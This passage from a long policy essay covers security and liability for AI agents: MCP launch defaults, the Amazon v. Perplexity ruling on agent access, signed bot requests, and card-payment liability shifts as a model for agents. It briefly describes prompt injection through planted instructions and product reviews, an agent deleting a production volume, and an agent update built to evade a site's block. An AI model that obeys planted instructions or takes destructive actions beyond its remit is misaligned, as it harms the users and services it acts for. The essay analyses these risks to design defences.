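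Hirschberg concedes that AI agents change the risk for all these tools. The tools' designers assumed that a person would read the file before the tool ran it, but an agent can now write the file itself after reading a planted instruction. Hirschberg suggests that MCP could adopt something like direnv's fingerprint. That might have stopped the Windsurf attack, since the agent's edit would have triggered a new request for approval.

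OX and ARMO both have a commercial interest in the dispute. OX's products now detect unsafe STDIO configurations, and Hirschberg recommends watching which programs start other programs, the kind of monitoring security vendors offer.

### Who could prevent it most cheaply

Judged only by the work involved, the libraries look like the better place for a fix, because MCP has ten official libraries and OX counts more than 200 affected open-source projects. In the PocketOS case, a fix by Railway would likewise have taken less work than separate fixes by its customers.

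But Railway could make deletions reversible without knowing which ones the customer wanted, whereas an MCP library can't undo a password theft after a malicious command has run. To block the command beforehand, the library would need rules for which commands are legitimate, and only the application's developer can supply them. The 200 projects would therefore still have to do much of the work even if the libraries changed.

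The end-to-end argument leads to a similar conclusion. Only the application knows whether a command came from its developer, a signed-in administrator or a stranger, so the complete check has to happen there. Saltzer and colleagues would still allow a partial check lower down if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but their M.I.T. example warns against relying on one. Developers who heard that the libraries now "block dangerous commands" might likewise stop checking who can reach their settings pages.

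These arguments support splitting the job. Applications should decide which commands to allow, and the libraries should make it hard to skip that decision by accident. Anthropic's reply makes a persuasive case that the libraries can't do the whole job, but a much weaker one that they should do nothing. Honest developers would need a few lines of code to fix a list of allowed commands at the start, and applications that need more freedom could turn the list off.

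The library maintainers' incentives don't favour such a change. If an attacker takes over a LangFlow server, the loss falls on whoever runs it and on the people whose data it holds. After making the change, the maintainers would mainly hear from developers whose programs had stopped working.

### Rules in the text and defaults in the code

Both sides tend to blur the difference between MCP's written specification and its official libraries, which most developers start from. OX calls its remedy a "protocol-level" change, although most of it would happen in the libraries. FastMCP defended its own library by saying that it starts a separate program "per the MCP specification". But the specification could require a host to start the server without requiring a library to accept arbitrary commands. The security firm Cantina shows that the official Python library has one field for a command and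 another for its arguments. The library could have asked for the name of a pre-approved server instead and still followed the specification.

The choice matters because written rules depend on developers reading and following them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a host that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command, warn that it is dangerous and wait for approval. It also recommends that the host run the server in a sandbox. These are good rules, but they don't clearly cover a web application where users type a configuration into a form. Developers may not follow even a clear rule, as the poor enforcement of PKCE on remote servers showed.

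A default in the libraries affects even software whose developers never read the rules. This is becoming more important because, according to the Model Context Protocol's August roadmap, many developers now build MCP software by pointing an agent at the official libraries. An agent that copies the usual way of launching a server will copy its weaknesses too. But a library has no interface for asking the user for consent, and its defaults don't apply to hosts whose makers wrote their own code. The written rules are still needed in those cases.

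Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, but Tom's Hardware reported in April that Anthropic was still responsible for the reference libraries, which complicates the question of who could change the default. MCP's security policy warns that the libraries' STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" and leaves it to whoever runs local servers to isolate them by reducing their privileges. However, the project says its Security Interest Group's remit includes the isolation of local servers.

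The roadmap also proposes that local servers use the same web message format as remote ones, still carried over STDIO. Developers would then have one format to support, but a host would still have to start the local server, and the roadmap doesn't propose changing how it does this. It does promise to make the libraries clearer and easier to use, and a pre-approved list of launch commands could be part of that work.

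## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a website may refuse an agent

An agent that uses MCP connects through an interface built for software. A browser agent uses the same web pages as people, so it can shop at a store whose owner never agreed to deal with agents. Amazon tried to keep out one such agent, the shopping assistant in AI company Perplexity's Comet browser, but couldn't reliably tell it apart from a human customer. Amazon then sued Perplexity, and the case became one of the first in which a US appeals court had to decide who is acting when an agent uses a website.

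### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that if a customer asks for printer paper, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out.

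Perplexity therefore makes the host application and runs the model behind it, while Amazon is the executing service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) stresses that only the browser contacts Amazon. The customer's password stays on her computer. After she logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string that identifies her on later visits, much as an access token would.

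This protects the password better than the rest of her account. If the Assistant opens her order history, a picture of that page may go to Perplexity. The Assistant's clicks also arrive from her computer with her cookie, so they look to Amazon like her own.

Amazon wanted Perplexity's browser, Comet, to show when its Assistant was active. With each request, every browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Comet could have used this string to identify the Assistant, which would also have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity decided not to.

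SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed to stop using agents on Amazon about a year before the lawsuit, then started again with Comet. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update designed to evade it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string after the first block.

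### From the injunction to the amended complaint

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Victims can also sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. The district court thought Amazon easily met that threshold because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

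On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She had earlier called the question close. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The courts paused the order during the appeal, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated it.

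Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August ruling depended on what those servers did, so it could be undermined if they did more than the judges believed.

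### Why the court decided that the user accessed Amazon

The Ninth Circuit's decision depends on the meaning of "access" in the CFAA. The Supreme Court has interpreted it as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or database. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or company. The Assistant is neither, so Smith treated it as a tool and asked who had used it to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the customer's computer made the connection. The court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

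Perplexity had likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at the checkout. Amazon had replied that Safari doesn't decide what to do next, whereas Perplexity's servers direct each step. Neither description is quite right, because the customer chooses the goal and Perplexity's model chooses most of the clicks. Congress had no reason to consider that division of work in the 1980s.

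Amazon relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it caused promotional messages to be sent to their Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable under the CFAA. Smith distinguishes the case because the earlier judges assumed that Power had accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had authorization. Smith writes that the cases differ in "several respects" but lists only this one, and acknowledges that the earlier decision implied access by Power.

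Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* offers a more practical distinction. In the law firm's reading, Power's own systems caused the messages to be sent on Facebook without first going through a user's machine.

Smith also cites the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's conduct counted as breaking into Amazon's computers, customers who asked it for printer paper might have aided a crime. The court doubted that Congress intended this.

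This seems right for a law against hacking. But because the court ruled only on access, it did not decide whose permission counts when a customer authorizes an agent that the website's owner has refused. It also said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). If the Assistant ordered forty boxes of paper instead of four, the ruling would not settle who should pay for the mistake.

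### How routing changes a developer's exposure

The appeals court placed Comet between *Power Ventures* and *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook showed its users. Unlike that extension, the Assistant clicks and makes purchases.

| Software | Who chose the actions on the site | Which computer contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
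|---|---|---|---|
| BrandTotal's extension | The user | The user's | Not liable for passive collection |
| Comet's Assistant | Perplexity's servers, at the user's request | The user's | Amazon unlikely to win on the evidence so far |
| Power Ventures | Power, with users' consent | Power's, in Cooley's reading | Liable after Facebook told it to stop |
| An agent in a browser on its developer's servers | The developer's servers, at the user's request | The developer's | Undecided |

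The second and fourth rows could describe the same model buying the same paper for the same customer. In one design, the customer's computer receives the instruction to click "buy" and sends the request to Amazon, while in the other the developer's computer sends it. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure to hacking claims by moving the browser from its servers to the customer's laptop, without improving the agent's behavior.

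The law firm Ropes & Gray tells developers that an agent is less likely to raise concerns under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if it contacts websites through the customer's device. Cooley, another law firm, also warns that agents carry more risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay.

Where an agent's browser runs affects safety, and the design the law now encourages is not always the safer one. A browser on the developer's servers may have to keep login cookies for thousands of customers in one place, where a thief could take them all. A browser on the customer's laptop avoids that risk, but it may also be logged in to her email and bank. An agent is about equally likely to follow an instruction hidden in a product review under either design, but on the laptop it could use those other logins to do more damage.

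The court left open whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains access to a website, even when the agent works through the customer's computer. The question could arise with an assistant that decides each night what the household needs and orders it while everyone is asleep. It uses the customer's computer, but the customer does much less of the directing.

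McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling, having called the district court's order a "shockingly poor effort". In comments on the same post, law professor Eric Goldman is more worried about where the law separates a user's actions from the software provider's. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, whose software helped brokers grab scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Goldman writes that the software's provider becomes the one who legally acts at some "undefined and currently invisible line". Developers will probably learn where that line is only through expensive lawsuits.

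### What Amazon can still do

The ruling took away one legal means of stopping agents but didn't require Amazon to let them in. Amazon can still block any agent it recognises, and in September it blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop there began to see a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

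Those conditions are the basis for a contract claim, which the Ninth Circuit expressly left open. Ropes & Gray cites LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ as an encouraging precedent for websites. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop hiQ from collecting public profiles, but a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

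Amazon's position is more awkward because its customers commit the clearest breach, and few retailers want to sue their customers. To hold Perplexity liable over its terms, Amazon would have to show that the company accepted them itself or wrongly led customers to break them. Goldman also sees a wider danger in relying on contracts. If every site sets its own terms for agents, people could face serious legal risk by failing to check them before giving an agent each task.

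### Security reasons and commercial reasons

Amazon (2025) gave security reasons in its 31 October letter demanding that Perplexity stop. It said Perplexity's terms allowed the company to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also said that Perplexity hid the Assistant, which interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks.

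The Ninth Circuit found the evidence for this weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since fixed them. But the court was judging only the evidence in this case, and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that prompt injection can succeed against an agent operating a computer even with safeguards on. A shopping site is a natural place to try it because anyone can post text there by writing a review.

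In the same letter, Amazon complained that Comet degraded the shopping experience, for example by not letting customers add products to an existing delivery. Customers can judge that for themselves and stop using the Assistant if they dislike it. Amazon also has money at stake, since it sells advertising on its pages, most of which is of no use to an agent. SiliconANGLE suggests that tens of billions of dollars in advertising may be the real reason for the dispute. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Perplexity as saying that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier.

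Amazon also has its own shopping assistant. EFF notes that Rufus, the assistant at the time, covered only products sold on Amazon, while Comet could compare prices across shops. In May 2026, Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) says appears by default in the search bar. Amazon has also offered "Buy For Me", which lets people shop from other brands in its app. In Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), the e-commerce analyst Scot Wingo says Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet and not just the back end.

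Amazon's objections to Muse mix the two kinds of reason in the same way. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Constantin adds that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses Amazon's personalised recommendations. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson also argued that agents should respect a business's decision "about whether or not to participate", an argument that would apply equally to a perfectly safe agent.

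News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 publishers, supported Amazon in a brief to the Ninth Circuit. Publishers earn money from subscriptions and advertising, and both depend on telling people from bots. Advertisers pay to reach human readers, and a link to a recommended product earns money only when a person follows it and buys. Disguised bots add to the cost of running a site and make it hard for the publisher to respond. The Alliance accepts that reading public pages doesn't violate the CFAA. But it argues that a customer may send an agent behind a login only if the site has made an agreement with the agent's maker.

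EFF's brief, filed three weeks earlier, argues against the district court's broad reading of the CFAA, which it says would let websites veto how people use public pages. Under that reading, a site could forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people rely on. Companies have used the CFAA against price comparison for decades. EFF cites an estimate that restrictions on comparing air fares cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year. It adds that ProPublica reporters used an automated program to show that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers.

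The best examples in both briefs are quite different from Comet. The Alliance mostly describes bots that copy articles in bulk, whereas the Assistant buys printer paper for one customer with an account. EFF cites screen readers and password managers, which don't decide what to buy. A shop can reasonably want to know when an agent is making that decision, and the customer can still have a fair reason to use one.

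A shop could address many of the security concerns without excluding agents. It could let them search and fill a basket but ask the customer to approve the purchase by text message, much as Crane proposed for deletions at Railway. To require approval only for agents' purchases, the shop has to know when an agent is present. But once an agent identifies itself, the shop can also turn it away for commercial reasons, so developers have a reason not to disclose their agents.

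OpenAI's software identifies itself by declared names such as ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches live web pages to answer questions. Amazon added two of these names to its robots.txt file, which tells bots which pages to avoid. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that bots can ignore the file, so it restrains only those willing to obey it. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well.

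### Signed requests

The user-agent string has another weakness, which is that any program can send any text. A malicious bot can call itself ChatGPT-User, and an agent can call itself Chrome. Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers at Cloudflare began promoting in 2025, replaces the claim with a cryptographic signature. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
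2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a few details, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time when the signature expires. It also tells the site where to find the public key.
3. The site, or a company that filters the site's traffic, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches those details and is still valid.
4. The site then applies whatever policy it has chosen for that operator.

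Only someone with the private key could have produced the signature. A thief who copies the signature can't use it at another site, and it soon expires. Until then, the thief might reuse it at the same site unless the operator adds a one-time number and the site checks for repeats.

OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent in this way. Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for a large share of the world's websites, can check the signatures for their customers. In October 2025, while Amazon was preparing to sue Perplexity, its cloud business added signing to a browser that it rents out for agents, so that those agents would meet fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, has set up a working group on the method, and payment companies have built on it to recognise agents at the checkout.

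A valid signature shows which operator sent a request, but not whether the request is a good idea. If an agent reads a planted review and orders the wrong product, it signs that order like any other. The signature also doesn't show that a customer asked for the purchase. Anyone can buy a web address and publish a key, so a site has to decide which operators to trust. Many sites will leave that decision to Cloudflare or a similar company, which gives those companies considerable power over new developers.

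Identification does make it easier to respond to harm. A site can complain to the right company, limit how fast that company's agents can act, or block them without blocking everyone else. If the PocketOS agent had signed its request, Railway would still have deleted the volume, but its records would have shown that an agent sent the command.

Signing suits agents that run on their developer's servers, where the private key can stay secret. It suits Comet less well, because a key stored on every customer's laptop would soon leak. Perplexity's servers could sign each request and send the signature to the browser, but that would involve the servers more closely in contacting Amazon, and their limited involvement helped Perplexity avoid liability in August.

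Web Bot Auth would not have settled this dispute either, because Perplexity refused even a plain text label. An unsigned request could come from an agent or a person's browser, so a shop can't refuse all unsigned requests without turning away human customers. It has to keep guessing from behaviour which visitors are agents, or give agents a reason to identify themselves, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a promise not to block them.

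## Card payments: how liability rules moved security

Amazon couldn't make Perplexity label its agent. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have more influence over the banks and shops that use them, because the networks decide which company pays when a thief uses a card. They have used this power to make banks and shops replace their equipment, with mixed effects on fraud.

### How a chargeback moves a loss

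When a customer buys a $100 coat by card, the shop's terminal sends a request to the shop's bank, called the acquirer. The card network passes the request to the bank that issued her card, called the issuer, which decides whether to approve the payment. The money later moves in the opposite direction, minus fees. Both banks have contracts with the network, and the shop (the merchant) has one with its acquirer.

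If the customer finds a $100 payment she never made, she complains to her issuer. The issuer refunds her and can issue a chargeback, which sends the payment back through the network with a code for the reason. The acquirer then takes $100 from the merchant, who can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery. If the banks can't agree, the network decides. A network can therefore move a category of losses from one party to another by changing its rules.

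US law limits how much customers can lose to card fraud. *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), caps a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, or at zero if the thief used only the card number online. For debit cards, the limit in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* depends on how soon the customer reports the problem. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing owes at most $50, and one who reports it later owes up to $500. If she leaves a fraudulent payment on her statement unreported for more than 60 days, she has unlimited liability for later thefts that a prompt report would have prevented.

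Benton (2025) gives an example in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. A thief steals a debit card on Monday, and the customer notices the same day. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the customer tells the bank on Friday. She is liable for $50 of the first payment and $450 of the second. The bank can't charge her more for being careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. The card networks' own rules usually reduce her share to zero.

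### Disputed withdrawals in Britain and America

*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes how differently American and British banks once handled disputes over cash machines. After a US court believed a customer over her bank's experts, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. False claims under the American rule cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year.

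The British banks' denials also kept them from learning about their own failures. Anderson estimates that a bank with 50,000 staff, issuing cards and PINs through its branches, might expect employees to steal cards and PINs about twice per business day. The stolen cards were mostly used at machines near the victim's home. Banks took this as a sign that the customer had been careless, and kept no central record of complaints that might have shown they were wrong.

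In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During a lawsuit by customers, the official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the rate was one in 10,000. At that rate, a person who used a machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of an error.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson later drew a general lesson from these disputes, that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. He reports that US banks had much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers had to prove the bank wrong. The US banks also spent less on security, but used the money more effectively.

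This comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in other ways. Anderson was also an expert witness for the customers in the British lawsuit, in which 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million (Anderson, 2015, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*). Bearing the losses probably gave American banks a reason to look for fraud, but it didn't make them adopt any particular safeguard. Visa and Mastercard expected banks on their cash-machine networks to use security modules, locked-down computers that hide PINs and keys from the bank's programmers, but by late 1990 only 300 of at least 1,000 US processing centres had bought one.

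### The chip-card liability shift of October 2015

The networks later tied liability to one safeguard, the chip. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes copying nearly useless, but only if the shop's terminal can read chips. American issuers generally paid for counterfeit fraud, so shops had little reason to buy new terminals. Because few terminals could read chips, banks had little reason to issue chip cards.

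In 2011 and 2012 the US networks announced that this would change on 1 October 2015. Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* explains who would pay for in-store counterfeit fraud after that date. (EMV is the chip standard, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.)

| Card that the thief copied | Shop's terminal | Who paid before | Who pays after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer | Issuer |
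| Stripe only | Chip | Issuer | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Issuer | Merchant |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer | Issuer |

According to a summary of the rule in The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, the party with the better technology wins the chargeback, and the issuer pays if their technology is equal.

Changing that one row was enough to give both sides a reason to adopt the chip. An issuer that sent out chip cards could pass its counterfeit losses to any shop with an old terminal, so it gained even if no shop upgraded. Once most cards had chips, a shop could avoid those losses only by upgrading. In Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model of accidents, by contrast, both parties take too little care because each relies on the other. To apply the card rule, the network also needed to know only which party had adopted the chip, so nobody had to work out who the least-cost avoider was.

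According to EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?*, the shift was not a mandate and carried no penalty for missing the date. But staying with the magnetic stripe became expensive. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks*, found that merchants' fraud losses on in-person signature payments rose sixfold. Merchants lost over 9 basis points on stripe payments, or more than $900 per $1 million, and about 0.02 basis points, or $2 per $1 million, on payments where a chip terminal read a chip card.

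For a café taking $100,000, the saving would be only about $90 a year, which might not pay for a terminal. Before the deadline, Chicago Fed (2015) expected smaller merchants and banks to fall behind, partly because chip cards cost up to ten times as much as stripe cards. The networks gave petrol stations more time, first setting a deadline of October 2017 for fuel pumps and later moving it to October 2020.

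Adoption still rose quickly. Visa counted 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million by June 2019. Hayashi (2025) reports in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* that chip-to-chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

The effect on fraud is harder to establish. By March 2019, counterfeit losses had fallen 87% at merchants that had completed the upgrade and 62% at all US merchants, according to Visa (2019). The 62% figure is the better measure because thieves can move to shops with old terminals. Mastercard's figures suggest that they did, as counterfeit costs rose 77% at larger merchants that hadn't finished upgrading (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015*, 2016).

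Federal Reserve data on debit cards show less improvement. Hayashi calculates that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 in 2021. It then fell to 8.0 in 2023, according to Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026). These figures don't necessarily contradict Visa's, which include credit cards and stop in early 2019, but they make it hard to say that the chip solved counterfeit fraud.

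Hayashi suspects that one reason is that cards kept their magnetic stripe. Criminals copy the stripe with a hidden reader and put the data on a card whose chip they have deliberately damaged. When the terminal can't read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe, so the chip protects fewer payments than the adoption figures suggest. US networks like Visa and Mastercard also never generally required a PIN with the chip, and in 2018 they dropped the signature requirement too. On those networks, debit fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points.

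Some fraud also moved online, where a shop has no chip to read. The Federal Reserve (2018) estimated that, across all cards, the in-person fraud rate fell from 12.17 to 9.34 basis points between 2015 and 2016, while the remote rate rose from 15.45 to 18.71. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, doubts that the US had the surge in online fraud rates that many countries saw after adopting chips. For debit cards on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's, the online rate had already climbed from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points between 2013 and 2015, and it rose more slowly over the next two years. Online debit spending on those networks also grew, from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021.

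Online payments accounted for 54.3% of fraud losses on debit cards from larger issuers in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. Total losses had risen from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, and who paid for them had also changed.

| Share of debit fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
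| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% |

The cardholders' share is surprising because Hayashi found no change in their legal protection or the networks' rules between 2011 and 2021. Issuers may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report thefts, but nobody has established the cause. If issuers did become stricter, part of the loss has shifted back to cardholders, the people least able to improve the system, as happened earlier in Britain.

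### 3-D Secure and the cost of an extra step

Merchants generally bear the losses from fraud in online payments. If a merchant uses 3-D Secure, which Visa introduced in 2001, the bank that issued the card checks the customer's identity during checkout and usually takes the loss if the payment still turns out to be fraudulent.

In the first version, customers typically had to type a password into a pop-up window or a frame on the shop's page. Some had forgotten the password or distrusted the window, and gave up on the purchase. These lost sales could easily cost a shop more than fraud did. In 2021, merchants lost $13.40 per $10,000 of sales to online debit fraud on Visa-type networks. If a shop earns a hypothetical 20% margin and the check drives away 1% of its sales, it loses $20 of profit per $10,000. It would be better off skipping the check and paying for the fraud, even if the check stopped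 all fraud.

Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson criticised the design of 3-D Secure in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010). The frame that asked for the customer's password had no address bar, so she couldn't tell whether it came from her bank or a thief. Some banks let her choose the password in the middle of a purchase after she typed in details such as her date of birth, which a thief might also know. Banks could then treat a correct password as evidence against her in a dispute, much as British banks had treated a correct PIN. Murdoch and Anderson wrote that 3-D Secure had spread further than better-designed login systems because it gave merchants a financial reason to use it. They wanted banks to authenticate the transaction itself, for example by texting the customer the amount and the shop's name.

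EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards company, published a redesign in 2016. The shop now sends the issuer details such as the customer's device and delivery address. The issuer can approve a payment that looks normal without asking the customer anything, and can request a fingerprint or one-time code for other payments. The system is more attractive to shops because fewer customers see the extra step.

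European law added pressure that the US lacked. Since September 2019, EU rules have required banks to check two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, for most online payments. Regulators delayed enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020. The bank must also tie the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee, which is close to what Murdoch and Anderson had asked for. Small and low-risk payments can be exempt.

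In 2023, online card fraud was 10.3 basis points in the European Economic Area and 19.2 in Australia, and Hayashi found that US debit rates were higher than both. This comparison is only suggestive, because countries differ in many ways besides authentication. In a closer comparison, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication rule may not apply. Payments abroad are probably riskier anyway, but the gap is so large that the checks likely help.

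### PCI DSS and the certified companies that thieves broke into

The networks also tell merchants how to protect card data. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which five networks launched in 2004, requires measures such as encrypting stored card numbers, restricting access to them and testing systems regularly. The networks enforce it mainly through contracts. A network can charge an acquirer when one of the acquirer's merchants fails to comply, and the acquirer can recover the money from the merchant. After thieves broke into the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's banks, which then charged Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to get the money back.

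Even with such penalties, many companies don't stay compliant with the standard. In Verizon's *Payment Security Report* series, the share of assessed organisations that were still fully compliant at an interim check fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, then recovered to 43.4% in 2020. These figures suggest that many organisations pass the annual assessment and then fail to maintain their controls, although the sample isn't random.

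Passing an assessment also doesn't guarantee safety. Assessors certified the payment processor Heartland in April 2008, and in January 2009 it disclosed a breach that eventually involved about 130 million cards. The retailer Target received its certificate in September 2013, and within three months thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers from its tills. After the Heartland breach, Visa said that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. This claim is hard to disprove, because an investigator who looks closely at any large company after a breach will probably find a requirement it missed.

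Many large merchants hire and pay the assessor who certifies them. Anderson had seen the same weakness in government-backed security evaluations, where the vendor pays a commercial laboratory to do the testing and the customer relies on the result. METR's review of Anthropic had a similar problem, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The chip rule avoids this problem because the terminal records whether it read a chip for each payment, so nobody has to judge a company's security as a whole.

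### Whether the same methods would work for agents

The chip deadline worked as a threat because every US bank and shop that took Visa cards was bound by Visa's rules, directly or through its acquirer. MCP has no equivalent. Anyone can download the libraries and run a server without signing anything, so the Agentic AI Foundation can't make a careless developer pay for a loss. PocketOS dealt with both Cursor and Railway, but no shared rules let any of the three charge a loss back to another. Bruce Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, gave diffuse liability as one reason the internet is insecure, and liability for what agents do is diffuse too.

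Some narrower contracts could help enforce safety controls. Anderson describes the economist Hal Varian's proposal for dealing with attacks in which thousands of hijacked home computers flood a website. A person might pay $100 to protect his own computer but hardly $1 to stop it attacking Amazon. Varian would charge the operators of the networks the flood comes from, because they have contracts with the computers' owners and can make them install protection. Model providers and host applications are in a similar position with deployers, and a hosting platform such as Smithery already sets terms for the servers it runs. Where agents spend money, the card networks' contracts apply, and the new payment standards for agents can build on them.

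Losses from agents are also harder to measure than card fraud. A fraudulent $100 payment is a $100 loss, and a card network can tell from millions of such losses a year whether a rule is working. Nobody has put a dollar value on the day Crane spent rebuilding bookings. If an agent publishes private code, the damage depends on who copied it and what they do with it. It can be hard even to establish what happened, because MCP servers don't have to keep logs. An industry that doesn't count complaints can misjudge its own failures for a long time, as the British banks did.

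A liability shift needs a safeguard that a party either used or didn't, and a record of which, but it doesn't need a precise measure of all harm. A few safeguards for agents are almost that clear-cut, such as a delay before a cloud host deletes a production volume, or tokens limited to one operation. A cloud host without the delay could agree to compensate customers, up to a fixed amount, for volumes that an agent deletes by mistake. "Good alignment training" would be a poor basis for such a rule, because the parties would argue about it after every loss, as they do about PCI compliance.

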